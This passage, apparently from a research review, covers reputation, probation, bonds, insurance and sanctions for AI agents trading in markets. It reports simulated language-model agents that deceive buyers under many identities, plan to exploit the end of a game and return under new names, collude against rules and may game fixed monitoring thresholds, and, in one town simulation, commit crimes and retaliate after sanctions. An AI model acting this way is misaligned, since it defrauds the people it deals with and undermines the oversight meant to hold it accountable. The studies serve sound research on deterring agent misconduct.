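3. The buyer gives feedback. If it is good, the contract frees the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, as large as the payment. Neutral feedback only frees the capacity, and bad feedback destroys it. If the buyer doesn't respond by a deadline, the contract treats this as neutral.

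In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed constant, but it grew 10,000-fold under two policies that simply added up positive feedback. This result follows from the mathematics, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works.

Bad feedback in this system effectively acts as an automatic sanction proportional to the offence. After a $40 fraud, the link from the weather service to the data seller is gone, and the seller can't restore it by taking a new name. But the trader's link to the weather service also shrinks by $40, even though the weather service did nothing wrong. Malicious buyers can exploit this by giving bad feedback on honest sellers. Zhang and colleagues limit the damage by capping the length of routes. With at most six links per route, each dollar a malicious buyer pays to honest agents can destroy at most five dollars of trust between them.

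The guarantee covers only what buyers can lose at any one time. If the trader discovers the invented port calls only after the feedback deadline, the capacity is already free again and the seller can repeat the fraud. Common payments also cost about 4 to 21 cents in network fees, which is acceptable for a forty-dollar file but not for a five-cent query.

### Rating sellers by who else pays them

AgentValve only works if agents adopt a new way of paying. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, tried to get similar protection from payments that agents had already made. They collected 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total. To rate unfamiliar sellers for a particular buyer, Anduin proceeds as follows:

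1. It lists the sellers that the buyer already pays.
2. It finds other buyers that pay the same sellers.
3. It looks for sellers that these other buyers pay and the first buyer doesn't. These are the candidates.
4. It scores each candidate by how much could flow from the buyer to a familiar seller, on to another buyer, and finally to the candidate. Past payments determine the capacity of each link.

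A fake buyer can enter this chain only by paying an honest seller that the targeted buyer already uses, so payments among the operator's own identities are not enough. Ramji and colleagues proved that a fraudulent seller's score cannot exceed what its operator has paid to such honest sellers, however many identities the operator has.

The strict version of this score produced ties for 78% of buyers, because a buyer's own past spending caps every candidate's score. A looser version multiplies that cap by the number of customers the familiar seller and the candidate share. Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a familiar seller. A second buyer has paid $8 each to this seller and a candidate, and a third has paid $1 to each. The candidate's strict score is 4, and its looser score is 8 because the two shared customers double the buyer's $4. The proof covers both versions.

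Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 813 buyers that later paid a seller they had never used before. The looser version ranked that seller first for about 23% of them, from lists of about 380 candidates. Ranking sellers by number of customers put the right seller first for only 4%. A simulated cheat had to spend $8,259 to rank first on all 813 lists, or 20% of the $41,331 these buyers had spent in total. Under a simple count of shared customers, which predicted the buyers' choices about equally well, the cheat had to spend only $358.

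The protection is weaker for individual buyers. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and the cheat could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. A place in the top 25 on all 813 lists cost $554, so an agent that compares a shortlist of sellers before buying gets much less protection than one would expect from the 20% figure. The cheat also receives something for the money it pays to honest sellers, so if the data seller needs weather data anyway, part of its false reputation is free.

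Anduin's main problem as a basis for a sanction ladder is that it has no bad reviews. If a buyer pays $40 for a fabricated file, the payment still counts in the seller's favour for 90 days. Anduin can keep new fake identities from rising, but someone else has to record the offences.

### One car dealer under nine names

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested whether buyers would detect such a seller on their own. They used language-model agents to simulate a used-car market with twelve seller identities and twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceptive dealer controlled none, three, six or nine of the seller identities. The dealer had only poor cars and described them as better ones, using a different writing style for each identity.

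Buyers saw up to five offers per round. In the main results, they also saw the share of positive votes among each seller's last ten votes. Once an identity's share fell below 30%, the dealer retired it and opened a new one, which started at 80%.

All sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. With three identities, the dealer took less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, which made up three-quarters of the sellers, it took 10–17%. But as the number of fraudulent identities rose from three to nine, buyers' bids per round fell from ten to about six. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores while the fraudulent ones fell to 40–50%, but the buyers didn't use this difference consistently.

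Two things reduced the fraud. One was prompting buyers to compare the price with the claimed quality, check the seller's score and consider their own past purchases. With six fraudulent identities and Gemini buyers, this cut the dealer's share of revenue by roughly 30% and brought the buyers from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

The other was training. Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and rewarded it partly for detecting fraud. Its detection rate rose only from 88% to 92%, although it held up as the number of fraudulent identities increased to about seven. The trained buyer bought from honest sellers only 17–33% of the time, so its caution probably lost them some sales.

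The dealer also benefited from a rule that gave each new identity a reputation score of 80%. Its used identities had scores of 40–50%, so replacing one improved its reputation. Karten and colleagues didn't test a lower starting score.

### Probation

A market that puts newcomers on probation restricts them until they have built a record. It can limit the size of their orders, hold back their payments for a while, and gradually relax both rules.

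Limiting the size of new sellers' orders reduces what they can gain by cheating. If they may only answer five-cent queries, a fabricated answer earns at most five cents. With one free warning and a 10% chance of detection, a replacement cost of $1 is enough to deter cheating, compared with $600 for the forty-dollar files. The market can therefore admit newcomers almost for free, as long as working their way up to the large files costs them about $600. But the limit has to apply to the operator rather than to each identity.

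Delayed payout requires escrow, and it lets the market return the money if the buyer complains before the seller is paid. It only helps if the delay is longer than buyers take to notice the fraud. If the trader discovers the invented port calls when official export figures come out six weeks later, a two-week delay is too short.

A good record is harder to replace when new identities gain trust slowly. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a ranking system in which new identities start with little influence and gain more over several reporting periods, or sooner if they have deposited money or can prove what software they run. Newcomers also get a minimum rank so that buyers can find them. But an operator can let twenty spare identities age at the same time, so the growth of influence should depend on sales to independent buyers rather than on age alone.

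AgentValve charges newcomers a non-refundable fee and gives them an equal amount of trust. A seller that pays $40 can receive orders worth $40 at a time. If it steals the first $40, it only recovers its fee, so a seller that repeatedly steals and starts over makes no profit as long as buyers report the fraud. An honest seller can reuse its $40 of trust after each order and earns more with every satisfied customer.

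Probation also costs honest newcomers money. A slow start is at least fairer than a flat fee, because sellers who earn less also lose less. In the example at the beginning of this section, a seller loses two months of normal earnings, which is $400 for a business that makes $200 a month and $20 for a hobbyist who makes $10. But a loss of $20 won't deter the hobbyist from fabricating $40 files, so small sellers would have to stay on small orders for longer. If an operator creates an agent for a single large job, probation may prevent the agent from ever doing it.

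### Patient sellers and second-hand accounts

Probation mostly stops cheats who are unwilling to wait. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which sellers running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered questions about their plans before they acted. With only ratings to restrain them, all of them planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them, and 63% planned to return under a new identity. Stated plans are weaker evidence than actions, but people behave similarly. The paper cites a study of eBay in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left.

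The network defences don't stop a patient seller either. In AgentValve, the data seller can earn a direct link worth $400 from the trader by selling it ten genuine files at $40 each. The seller can then accept ten orders at once and fabricate the files for all of them. Ramji and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming that no honest buyer has ever paid the fraudulent seller.

One partial remedy is to keep separate records for different kinds of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) proposes this because competence at one task doesn't reliably carry over to another. Separate records would also prevent a seller from qualifying to hold clients' money by answering thousands of cheap weather queries.

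A banned operator can also buy a good record. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell. The payment address resets when the token changes hands, but the ratings stay with the agent. If an honest record takes $400 to build, a buyer would normally pay about that much, so the trade alone doesn't make replacement cheap, but operators leaving the market may sell for much less. If the market reset the ratings after each sale, a seller could instead hand over the key to its wallet, which leaves no trace in the registry. Giving recent evidence more weight, as Gatta and colleagues do in their measure of maturity, helps because a stored account then loses value unless somebody keeps trading with it.

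All of these defences need more data than agent markets currently produce. Rated agents in the ERC-8004 registries have between two and seven feedback records on average, depending on the blockchain, and splitting them by task would leave even fewer. In the payment data of Ramji and colleagues, half of all buyer-seller pairs had made only one payment. The trust network that Zhang and colleagues derived from six months of Ethereum transactions had only 1,055 members and 1,628 links. For 44% of the sampled payments, no combination of routes had enough capacity, so AgentValve would have refused them even if the seller was honest. On artificial networks with six outgoing links per agent, nearly all payments went through when the system could split them over several routes.

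## How large must a bond be, and whom does it shut out?

A bond works even if the seller has no trading history. Suppose the data seller's operator must deposit $600 before the first sale and loses it if the seller is proven to have fabricated data. Registering a new market identity clears the seller's record but doesn't recover the $600. The operator must also deposit another $600 before the seller can trade under the new identity, though it will get that deposit back if the seller behaves.

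### Fees, deposits, escrow and stakes

Unlike an entry fee, a refundable deposit costs an honest operator only what the money could have earned elsewhere in the meantime.

*AgentCity* (2026), a design for agent markets that run on smart contracts, requires each agent to deposit 1,000 units of currency when it registers and refunds them when it leaves. Fifty fake agents would therefore tie up 50,000 units. However, the published registration code bans an agent without taking its deposit, so a banned operator could apparently deregister, collect the money and use it to register again from a new address. A deposit, like a delayed payout, also has to stay locked until buyers have had time to discover a fraud.

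Escrow holds the buyer's money rather than the seller's, so it can only cancel a sale. Deterring the data seller takes a penalty of at least $300. Returning the buyer's $40 covers part of that if the buyer notices the problem before the escrow pays out, but the other $260 has to come from another source. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that an agent that breaks the rules should lose the payment in escrow and also pay a penalty proportional to the seriousness of the violation.

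A fixed deposit can also be too small for the number of orders a seller accepts. A seller with $600 at risk can accept a hundred $40 orders at once, fabricate the work for all of them, and take $4,000. A deposit that grows with the volume of business fixes this.

### Calculating the stake

Gatta and colleagues calculate how large such a stake must be if the agent looks only at the current period. As a share of the business the agent handles, it is

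*(θ − f − κR/v) / (1 − a).*

Here *v* is the volume of business in the period, θ is the share of it that the agent could steal, and *f* is the fee the agent earns by staying honest. κR is the cost of getting back into business after a theft, not counting the stake, and *a* is the cost of tying up one dollar for the period.

Suppose an agent handles $10,000, could steal 60% of it, and charges a 5% fee. Each dollar it stakes costs it two cents to tie up, and getting back into business after a theft costs $50. The formula gives (0.6 − 0.05 − 0.005) / 0.98, or about 56%, so the stake must be roughly $5,560. At that stake, the agent nets about $390 whether it steals or works honestly. A thief takes $6,000 but loses the stake and pays $50, while an honest agent earns $500 in fees and pays $111 for the tied-up money.

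If getting back into business costs $2,000 instead, the required stake falls to about 36%, or $3,570. An agent that handles less than about $3,600 would then need no stake, because the re-entry cost alone would exceed what it could gain by stealing.

The formula leaves out the cost of doing the work. If honest service costs the agent $200, stealing becomes more attractive by that amount, and in the $50 case the stake has to rise to about 58%.

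It also assumes that the market always discovers a theft and takes the stake, and this assumption matters much more. If the market proves only half of all thefts and an undetected thief carries on as before, the agent in the $50 case needs a stake of about 114% of its volume. If the market proves one theft in ten, the stake has to be nearly seven times the volume. Few sellers could deposit that much, so a market with poor detection would usually do better to improve its checks than to require larger stakes.

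### How future business changes the amount

An agent that expects to stay in business also loses its future income when it steals. Suppose the agent in the $50 case values next period's income at 90% of this period's, and a new identity would attract almost no customers. Its honest income of $476 per period is then worth ten times that, or about $4,760. With a stake of $1,190, the agent gets no more from stealing than from staying honest. The required stake therefore falls from 56% to about 12%.

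The full numerical solutions of Gatta and colleagues show the same effect. In one, the short-run formula requires a stake of about 61%, but a stake of 30% is already enough to deter stealing at every reputation.

Larger stakes can also do harm. In the model, agents that always stay honest put no more effort into quality when the stake rises, and may put in less. Good work improves an agent's ratings and brings in more business, but that business is less profitable if each additional dollar of it requires a larger stake. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. They also suggest paying interest on it or accepting tokens that have few other uses. Such tokens would lower the cost for sellers, but they would compensate defrauded buyers poorly because they are hard to sell.

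A larger stake can make stealing more tempting if capital is expensive. Suppose an agent values next period's income at 97% of this period's and pays four cents per period for each dollar it ties up. Over its lifetime, an extra dollar of stake costs the agent $1.33 if it stays honest but only $1 if it steals. Under the paper's assumptions, a larger stake never makes an honest agent start stealing. It could if the stake cost more than the agent's fees, a case Gatta and colleagues leave for future work.

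### A deposit that changes with conduct

A market can graduate the penalty by taking only part of an agent's bond after a first offence. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) proposes this for agents that check and sell assets on a blockchain. An agent that has lost its whole bond might have to deposit a new one, and possibly pass another review, before it can take part again.

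Emons's argument for harsh first penalties applies here, and the operator can also withdraw the rest of its deposit and leave. If the data seller loses $150 of its $600 deposit, its operator can still withdraw the remaining $450 and put it towards the deposit for a new identity.

Raising the deposit after an offence has the same problem. If newcomers deposit $600 and sellers with one offence deposit $900, an operator with one offence will close the old account and return as a newcomer. Even for an operator who stayed, the increase would be a mild penalty, since tying up another $300 at 2% a month costs only $6 a month.

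Deposits work better if they start high and fall with good conduct. Newcomers might deposit $600, and sellers with a year of clean sales $300. After a first offence, an established seller would forfeit $150 and have to bring the deposit back up to $600. Starting again under a new name would also require $600, so it would not avoid the increase. The discount is also reasonable because established sellers have more future business to lose. But it should depend on sales to independent buyers, and the deposit should rise again if the seller suddenly takes on much larger orders.

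### Ethereum's penalty for failing together

Ethereum has used graduated forfeitures for years. Its validators are computers that propose and vote on new blocks, and their owners have deposited ether, the network's currency. An owner can lose part of the deposit if the validator signs conflicting messages, for example by proposing two different blocks for the same place in the chain. The signed messages prove the offence, so nobody has to judge intent.

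The penalty has three parts:

1. The network immediately takes 1/4096 of the validator's balance, according to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*, and begins to remove it. This initial penalty used to be much larger, at 1/32.
2. The rest of the deposit stays locked for 36 days, during which the validator loses about 0.05 ether for missing its duties.
3. Halfway through this period, the network adds a "correlation penalty".

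eth2book's *Part 2*, a chapter of an online book about Ethereum, gives the formula for the correlation penalty. If *B* is the validator's balance, *S* is the total balance of all validators slashed in the surrounding 36 days, and *T* is the balance of all active validators, the penalty is the smaller of *B* and 3*SB*/*T*. If 5% of the network's ether belongs to slashed validators, each of them loses 15% of its balance. If a third does, they lose everything.

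The penalty reaches owners who hide behind many accounts. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, explains that a large owner's mistakes are likely to show up in all its accounts at once, even if the accounts look separate.

An agent market could use the same formula. Suppose its sellers have deposited $1 million in total, and one operator runs a thousand copies of an agent under separate identities, each with a $100 deposit. Together the copies hold 10% of the deposits, so if the market catches all of them fabricating in the same month, each loses 30% of its deposit, and the operator loses $30,000. The market could impose this penalty without knowing that the copies had the same owner.

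By the same formula, however, a seller caught alone would lose three cents. Ethereum can be this lenient because a single validator can do little damage to the network. One invented file can do its buyer a lot of harm, so an agent market would need a substantial penalty for every offence and could add the correlation penalty on top.

Comparing offenders with the whole network also misses medium-sized groups. In September 2025, Ethereum slashed 40 validators, most of them connected to a single company, Ankr. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports that one of them lost 0.3 ether, then worth about $1,300. In a network of 500,000 validators, the round number that eth2book uses, 40 offenders with equal balances would face a correlation penalty of 0.024%. An agent market could instead base the penalty on the size of the group, for example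 by counting identities funded from the same wallet. An operator could still evade this penalty by using one copy at a time.

The most serious objection is that honest agents can fail together too. If a model update makes a thousand unrelated sellers invent records, the penalty is highest when each seller is least to blame. An attacker could cause the same result by hijacking many agents at once. A draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal would deliberately increase the penalty for validators that go offline together, including those that share software or a cloud provider, to encourage owners to use different suppliers. A similar rule for agents would encourage operators to use different models, but it would also punish operators for choosing the most reliable model when many others had chosen it too.

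Ethereum's experience also suggests that a system designed to stop attackers may mostly catch careless people. According to eth2book, nearly all slashings up to the time it was written happened because someone ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps to keep it online. The book calls the initial penalty, then still 1/32, unduly harsh on small owners.

### When the deposit is too small or too expensive

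A bond large enough to deter a fraud may be far too small to cover the loss it causes. If a trader loses $50,000 on a wheat deal because a data seller invented port calls, the $300 penalty that deters the seller covers less than 1% of the loss. If a third party hijacks the agent, the operator gains nothing, so the agent's usual gain from cheating is no basis for setting the size of the bond.

Without a bond, business customers may not be well compensated either. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit the companies' liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

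Poor but honest operators have the opposite problem, because they may be unable to afford the bond. In the example above, the agent had to deposit $5,560 to earn $500 in fees. A stake proportional to volume at least lets a newcomer start small, since $100 of business requires at most $56. But a newcomer that can expand only by adding its profits to the stake will grow slowly. It earns about 7% on its stake each period, before re-entry and labour costs, so it needs around 69 periods to grow from $100 of business to $10,000, or nearly six years if a period is a month.

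*The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests letting agents pledge their reputation instead of money. This doesn't help newcomers, who have no reputation to pledge. It would also let cheats in almost for free as long as a false review costs less than six cents.

If operators only want to make money in the market, a forfeiture that exceeds the expected gain makes cheating unprofitable for a large company as well as for a hobbyist. But an operator that can profit elsewhere may be willing to lose the bond. For example, someone who has bet on a rise in wheat prices could pay the data seller to invent port calls and make far more than the bond. A market can exclude the operator if it knows who that is. Cosmos, a network of blockchains, has a design for taking a larger share of the deposit from larger validators. In an anonymous market, an operator could avoid this by splitting its business among several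 small identities.

### Losing a deposit by mistake

False accusations cost sellers more when the penalty is money. Suppose the data seller delivers 20 files a year at a profit of $10 each, or $200 in total. It forfeits $300 whenever the market finds a fabrication, and the market wrongly flags 1% of genuine files as fabricated. An honest seller would then lose an average of $60 a year, or 30% of its profit.

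Hua and colleagues built a system that makes such forfeitures nearly automatic. The provider, who runs the agent, promises, for example, that the agent will email only people on a certain list, and deposits money behind the promise. The system records the agent's actions, and if a user files a claim, an independent verifier checks the record against the promise. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives a fixed sum from the deposit. The provider also loses if it fails to produce the record within three days. Users must also post a bond when they file a claim, and it goes to the provider if the claim fails.

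In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the agents kept more structured records, such as explicit approvals from users. The system raised false alarms in 6.7% of the runs without a violation, or 7.4% with these records. At 6.7%, our honest data seller would lose about $400 a year, twice what it earns, if buyers filed a claim after every false alarm. Taking only part of the bond after a first finding would reduce this loss.

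Recording a session costs less than a cent in network fees, but the system can enforce only rules that a program can check from the record. It might show that the data seller never contacted a port authority's server before delivering a file, but it could not show that a particular port call reported in the file was false without something in the record to compare it with.

Paying the deposit to the injured user also creates a loophole. A provider that knows how to make its agent break a promise can pose as a user, file claims and recover its own deposit before real victims can claim it. Hua and colleagues note that everyone can see when a deposit has been drained, so the provider would lose its reputation. But a provider that can easily replace its identity has little reputation to lose. Ethereum avoids the loophole by destroying most of what it takes, but then the victims get nothing. AgentCity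 would split the money equally between the market's treasury and an insurance pool.

### Insurers and sponsors

Hu and Chen (2025), in *Insured Agents*, propose that insurers provide the deposit on behalf of agents in return for a premium. The insurer examines an agent before accepting it and can inspect the agent's private records. If a claim succeeds, the insurer's deposit compensates the user. The agent may have to put up a smaller deposit, or deductible, which the insurer takes after proven misconduct.

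In Hu and Chen's model, compensating the user requires an insurer's deposit at least as large as the user's loss. To deter cheating, the agent's deductible plus the value of its future business must exceed what it gains by cheating. Users must also find it worthwhile to take a wrongly rejected claim to an independent verifier, which the model assumes never makes mistakes.

Suppose our agent with $10,000 of business pays a deductible of $600 and an insurer deposits the rest. If the agent can steal $6,000, its future business must be worth more than $5,400 to deter theft. The prospect of losing that business won't deter an operator who can buy another policy under a new name. Insurance makes it easier for operators with little money to enter the market, but it deters cheating only if insurers know who they are insuring. Insurers have reason to find out, since their own money is at risk. They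 could also raise premiums after each claim, which would amount to a private sanction ladder.

A sponsor, such as an established agent that guarantees a newcomer with its own deposit, can do much the same without a premium. An operator gains little by sponsoring itself, because it still has to put up the money. But the market must not let the same $600 guarantee a hundred agents at once. Insurers face a similar danger when many of their customers use the same model, because one faulty update could lead to claims from all of them. Insurance also needs reliable estimates of losses, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) criticizes earlier proposals for taking these estimates as given instead of deriving them from what agents do.

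Companies have begun to sell such insurance:

- AIUC, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, emerged in July 2025. Its AIUC-1 standard combines existing safety frameworks with checks designed for agents, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- In August 2026, Lovable became the first platform for coding agents with an AIUC-1 certificate, which comes with insurance underwritten at Lloyd's of London, according to Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*.
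- In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate liability policy for AI agents at small and medium-sized firms. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, explains that it covers cases outside standard policies, which increasingly exclude AI.

These policies insure companies that an insurer can identify, so they don't yet help an anonymous operator enter a permissionless market. Agentverse, an agent marketplace, has payments and star ratings but no insurance or lending, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026). The Agentic Risk Standard, an open-source proposal in *Quantifying Trust* (2026), sets out how escrow, collateral, claims and reimbursement should work for each job. Fortune (2026) reports that the standard's creators include researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Columbia University.

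Other insurers are pulling back. Afroze, in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, describes moves by AIG and W.R. Berkley to exclude AI from standard corporate policies, and says specialised cover is still scarce. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that the vast majority of the risk from agents still falls under older policies that don't mention it or charge for it. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, while only one in five businesses in another said they had mature controls for autonomous agents. Insurers that misjudge their customers this badly will probably overcharge careful operators and undercharge careless ones.

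## Do AI agents behave better when they are sanctioned or threatened with sanctions?

A bond deters only someone who minds losing it. The data seller's operator presumably does, since it wants to make money. But when a language model invents port calls without being told to, the agent itself has decided to cheat, and forfeiting $300 may not influence its next decision.

Researchers have fined, suspended and threatened language-model agents in simulated markets, towns and offices, with conflicting results. In one experiment, escalating fines nearly eliminated severe collusion. In another, the agent that received almost all the sanctions typically offended again within an hour of simulated time.

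### A ladder for colluding firms

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete sanction ladder on agents that ran competing firms. Two firms made the same two products and decided every round how much of each to produce. The price fell as their combined output rose. Economists call this a Cournot duopoly. Earlier experiments had shown that language-model agents in such a market often collude without exchanging messages. Each firm concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival, so neither has to compete.

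Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets with no rules against collusion, 90 with a written prohibition in the agents' instructions, and 90 with the ladder of sanctions. The agents used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairings and three mixed pairings. Each agent was instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit, could see the last 30 rounds, and kept notes from one round to the next.

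In the markets with the ladder, a program watched quantities and market shares for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing their output in step. It could impose three kinds of penalty:

1. A warning, which cost the firm nothing.
2. A fine of 35% of the round's profit, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200.
3. Suspension, which stopped the firm from producing anything for a fixed time, such as five rounds.

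Warnings and suspensions also expired, and after two clean rounds a firm earned a credit it could use to lower its fine by one level. But it got no relief while the market was still too concentrated, which roughly means that one firm had more than 77% of a product's sales.

Without rules, half of the markets ended in severe collusion. The ladder of sanctions cut that share to 5.6% and reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written prohibition cut the share only to 44.4%, although it banned market division by name and warned that somebody might be watching. Firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the prohibition than without it.

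The threat of penalties alone was not enough. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine of the 90 markets had no penalties. The rules prevented another 244 suspensions because the firms hadn't coordinated for enough rounds in a row. Some firms learned slowly. One that ran on GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028.20 in fines by round 25 and faced a fine of its entire profit, but it still had no clean rounds.

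Even the lowest fine probably made detected collusion unprofitable. If a firm earns $800 in an ordinary round and $1,000 by dividing the market, a 35% fine leaves it with $650. Average total profit was only 16% lower with the ladder than without rules, which suggests that the gain from collusion was also modest.

The fines may not be the only reason the firms behaved better. In every round, the ladder's notices also told each firm its own status, its rival's status and how to recover, which meant spreading its production across both products. The written prohibition gave no such feedback. The experiment had no group of firms that received the same notices but paid no fines, so it cannot show how much the fines themselves mattered.

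The experiment also measured success by concentration and specialisation, two of the things the program penalised. Two firms could avoid fines by spreading their output more evenly and still keep prices high by producing little. Lower profits suggest that competition did increase, but the fines probably account for part of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

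### A town with one persistent offender

Sanctions failed almost completely on the worst offender in a simulated town of ten agents, described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026). All ten ran on the same Grok model, chosen because Grok agents had been extremely violent in an earlier simulation by the company Emergence AI. Each agent took one turn per game hour. Agents could work, talk, vote and report crimes, but also punch, intimidate or rob other agents or set fire to buildings.

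Study 1 compared a town with no enforcement to one where software blocked these four criminal actions before they took effect. The town with no enforcement averaged about 12 crimes per run. The town with blocking had none, although its agents attempted 87 crimes in three runs.

Study 2 added sanctions. A victim or witness could report a crime, and if the report was proven, the offender lost Influence, a measure of standing that also determined its pay for work. In one version, proof depended on witnesses, and reports were proven at the same rates at which police in New South Wales take legal action, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In the other version, every action left a signed record, so every true report was proven. Few victims walked to the police station to report crimes, so Study 3 let them report from anywhere.

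| Condition | All crimes | Crimes by the nine other agents | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 0 |
| Study 2, sanctions with witness proof | 267 | 18 | 17 |
| Study 2, sanctions with signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 |
| Study 2, blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study 3, sanctions with witness proof | 154 | 28 | 21 |
| Study 3, sanctions with signed record | 118 | 11 | 36 |

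Each row adds up five runs, which lasted three game days in Study 2 and two in Study 3.

The tenth agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. In Study 3 it received 54 of the 57 sanctions. A sanctioned agent's next crime came a median of one game hour later, so it usually offended again on its next turn. Only eight of the sanctions were not followed by another crime, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run. Offenders also committed 32 crimes in Study 3 against agents that had reported them.

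Anchor's profile included instructions to "manufacture productive conflict" and to use physical confrontations. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty, so a sanction gave it more of what it had been instructed to seek.

The sanctions were also too small to deter an agent that did weigh gains against losses. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an offender gained 80 points of Influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. Since agents reported only about a third of crimes, the expected loss was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. To deter such an agent, the sanction would have had to be about 240 points with the record and 500 with witnesses.

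A heavier sanction might still have failed, because Anchor doesn't seem to have committed crimes for gain. When the experimenters switched off the effects of Influence in some runs of Study 2, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three.

The other nine agents behaved more as deterrence theory predicts. In Study 2, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with witness proof and 9 with the signed record. But the prompt also told agents how certain proof was, so the study can't separate the effect of the record from that of the statement. Crime also varied widely between runs under the same conditions. With sanctions and the signed record, one run had 2 crimes and another had 123.

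These studies test deterrence only narrowly. They used one model, three to five runs per condition, and a main offender whose instructions encouraged misbehavior. Two of the three authors designed the protocol behind the signed record, and all three designed the system that does the blocking, so they have a stake in showing that blocking works better than punishment. However, they registered their hypotheses in advance, reported every run, and published their data.

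### What blocking can and cannot stop

There were no crimes under blocking because the software made them impossible, but blocking didn't reform the agents. The software refused 124 attempts in Studies 1 and 2, 109 of them by Anchor. In one run of Study 1, which allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and started punching instead. Blocking therefore only prevents the actions on the list.

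The software also has to recognise a forbidden action before it happens. That was easy in the town, where every crime had its own command. A marketplace could stop the data seller from withdrawing a client's money, but it can't block an invented port call that looks exactly like a genuine one. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure what honest agents lose when software restricts their actions. They recommend sanctions for misconduct that nobody can block in advance.

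*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared blocking and punishment in a market. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so they had to barter. An agent could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Each set of rules ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, the experimenters added four simple programs that always cheated, and by round 151 there were 16.

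Four of the rules they tested matter here:

- With mediation, two agents could hand their trade to a neutral program, and then neither of them could cheat. This cost nothing.
- Under a ladder that Ng and Shen adapted from *Institutional AI*, agents faced a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, then a suspension of three rounds.
- A court charged 1 point to hear a complaint. A guilty agent paid 5 points and its victim received 3. An agent that filed a false or invalid complaint paid another 2.
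- With costly sanctions, any agent could anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from another.

The table shows how many points the average honest agent earned.

| Rule | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 added cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Ladder | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
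| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

In the first 50 rounds, the market with the sanctions ladder did exactly as well as the one with communication only, so there is no sign that the ladder improved the language-model agents' behaviour. It did better than the communication-only market after the cheating programs arrived. No penalty can deter a program that always cheats, so the ladder probably helped by suspending them. Earnings were also most equal in the market with the ladder.

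Ng and Shen explain the poor result for costly sanctions by free-riding, since every agent would rather leave the punishing to others. This can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished anyone, the market should have done about as well as the one with communication only. It did 41% worse even before the cheating programs arrived. Agents may have punished each other too much, since every sanction destroys 4 points in total. The result may also be due to chance, because Ng and Shen ran each rule only once.

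Mediation clearly worked best. Agents used it for 58% of trades, and none cheated in the rest. But every unit of a good in that market was the same. Like escrow, mediation guarantees that the data seller sends a file, but not that the port calls in it are real.

### When agents punish one another

In Ostrom's villages, the people who punished offenders were often other users of the commons. Economists study this kind of punishment with a public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the players, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. People usually contribute less over time unless they can punish those who contribute little.

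In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds. At the start of every round, each agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. In the first group, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or take three from it.

In a similar experiment with people, almost all of them moved to the group with sanctions, where they punished more often than they rewarded. Llama-3.3-70B also chose that group almost every time and contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens, slightly more than people did. But every model in the experiment rewarded more often than it punished. Llama-3.3-70B used only about six punishments for every hundred rewards, and GPT-4o used almost none.

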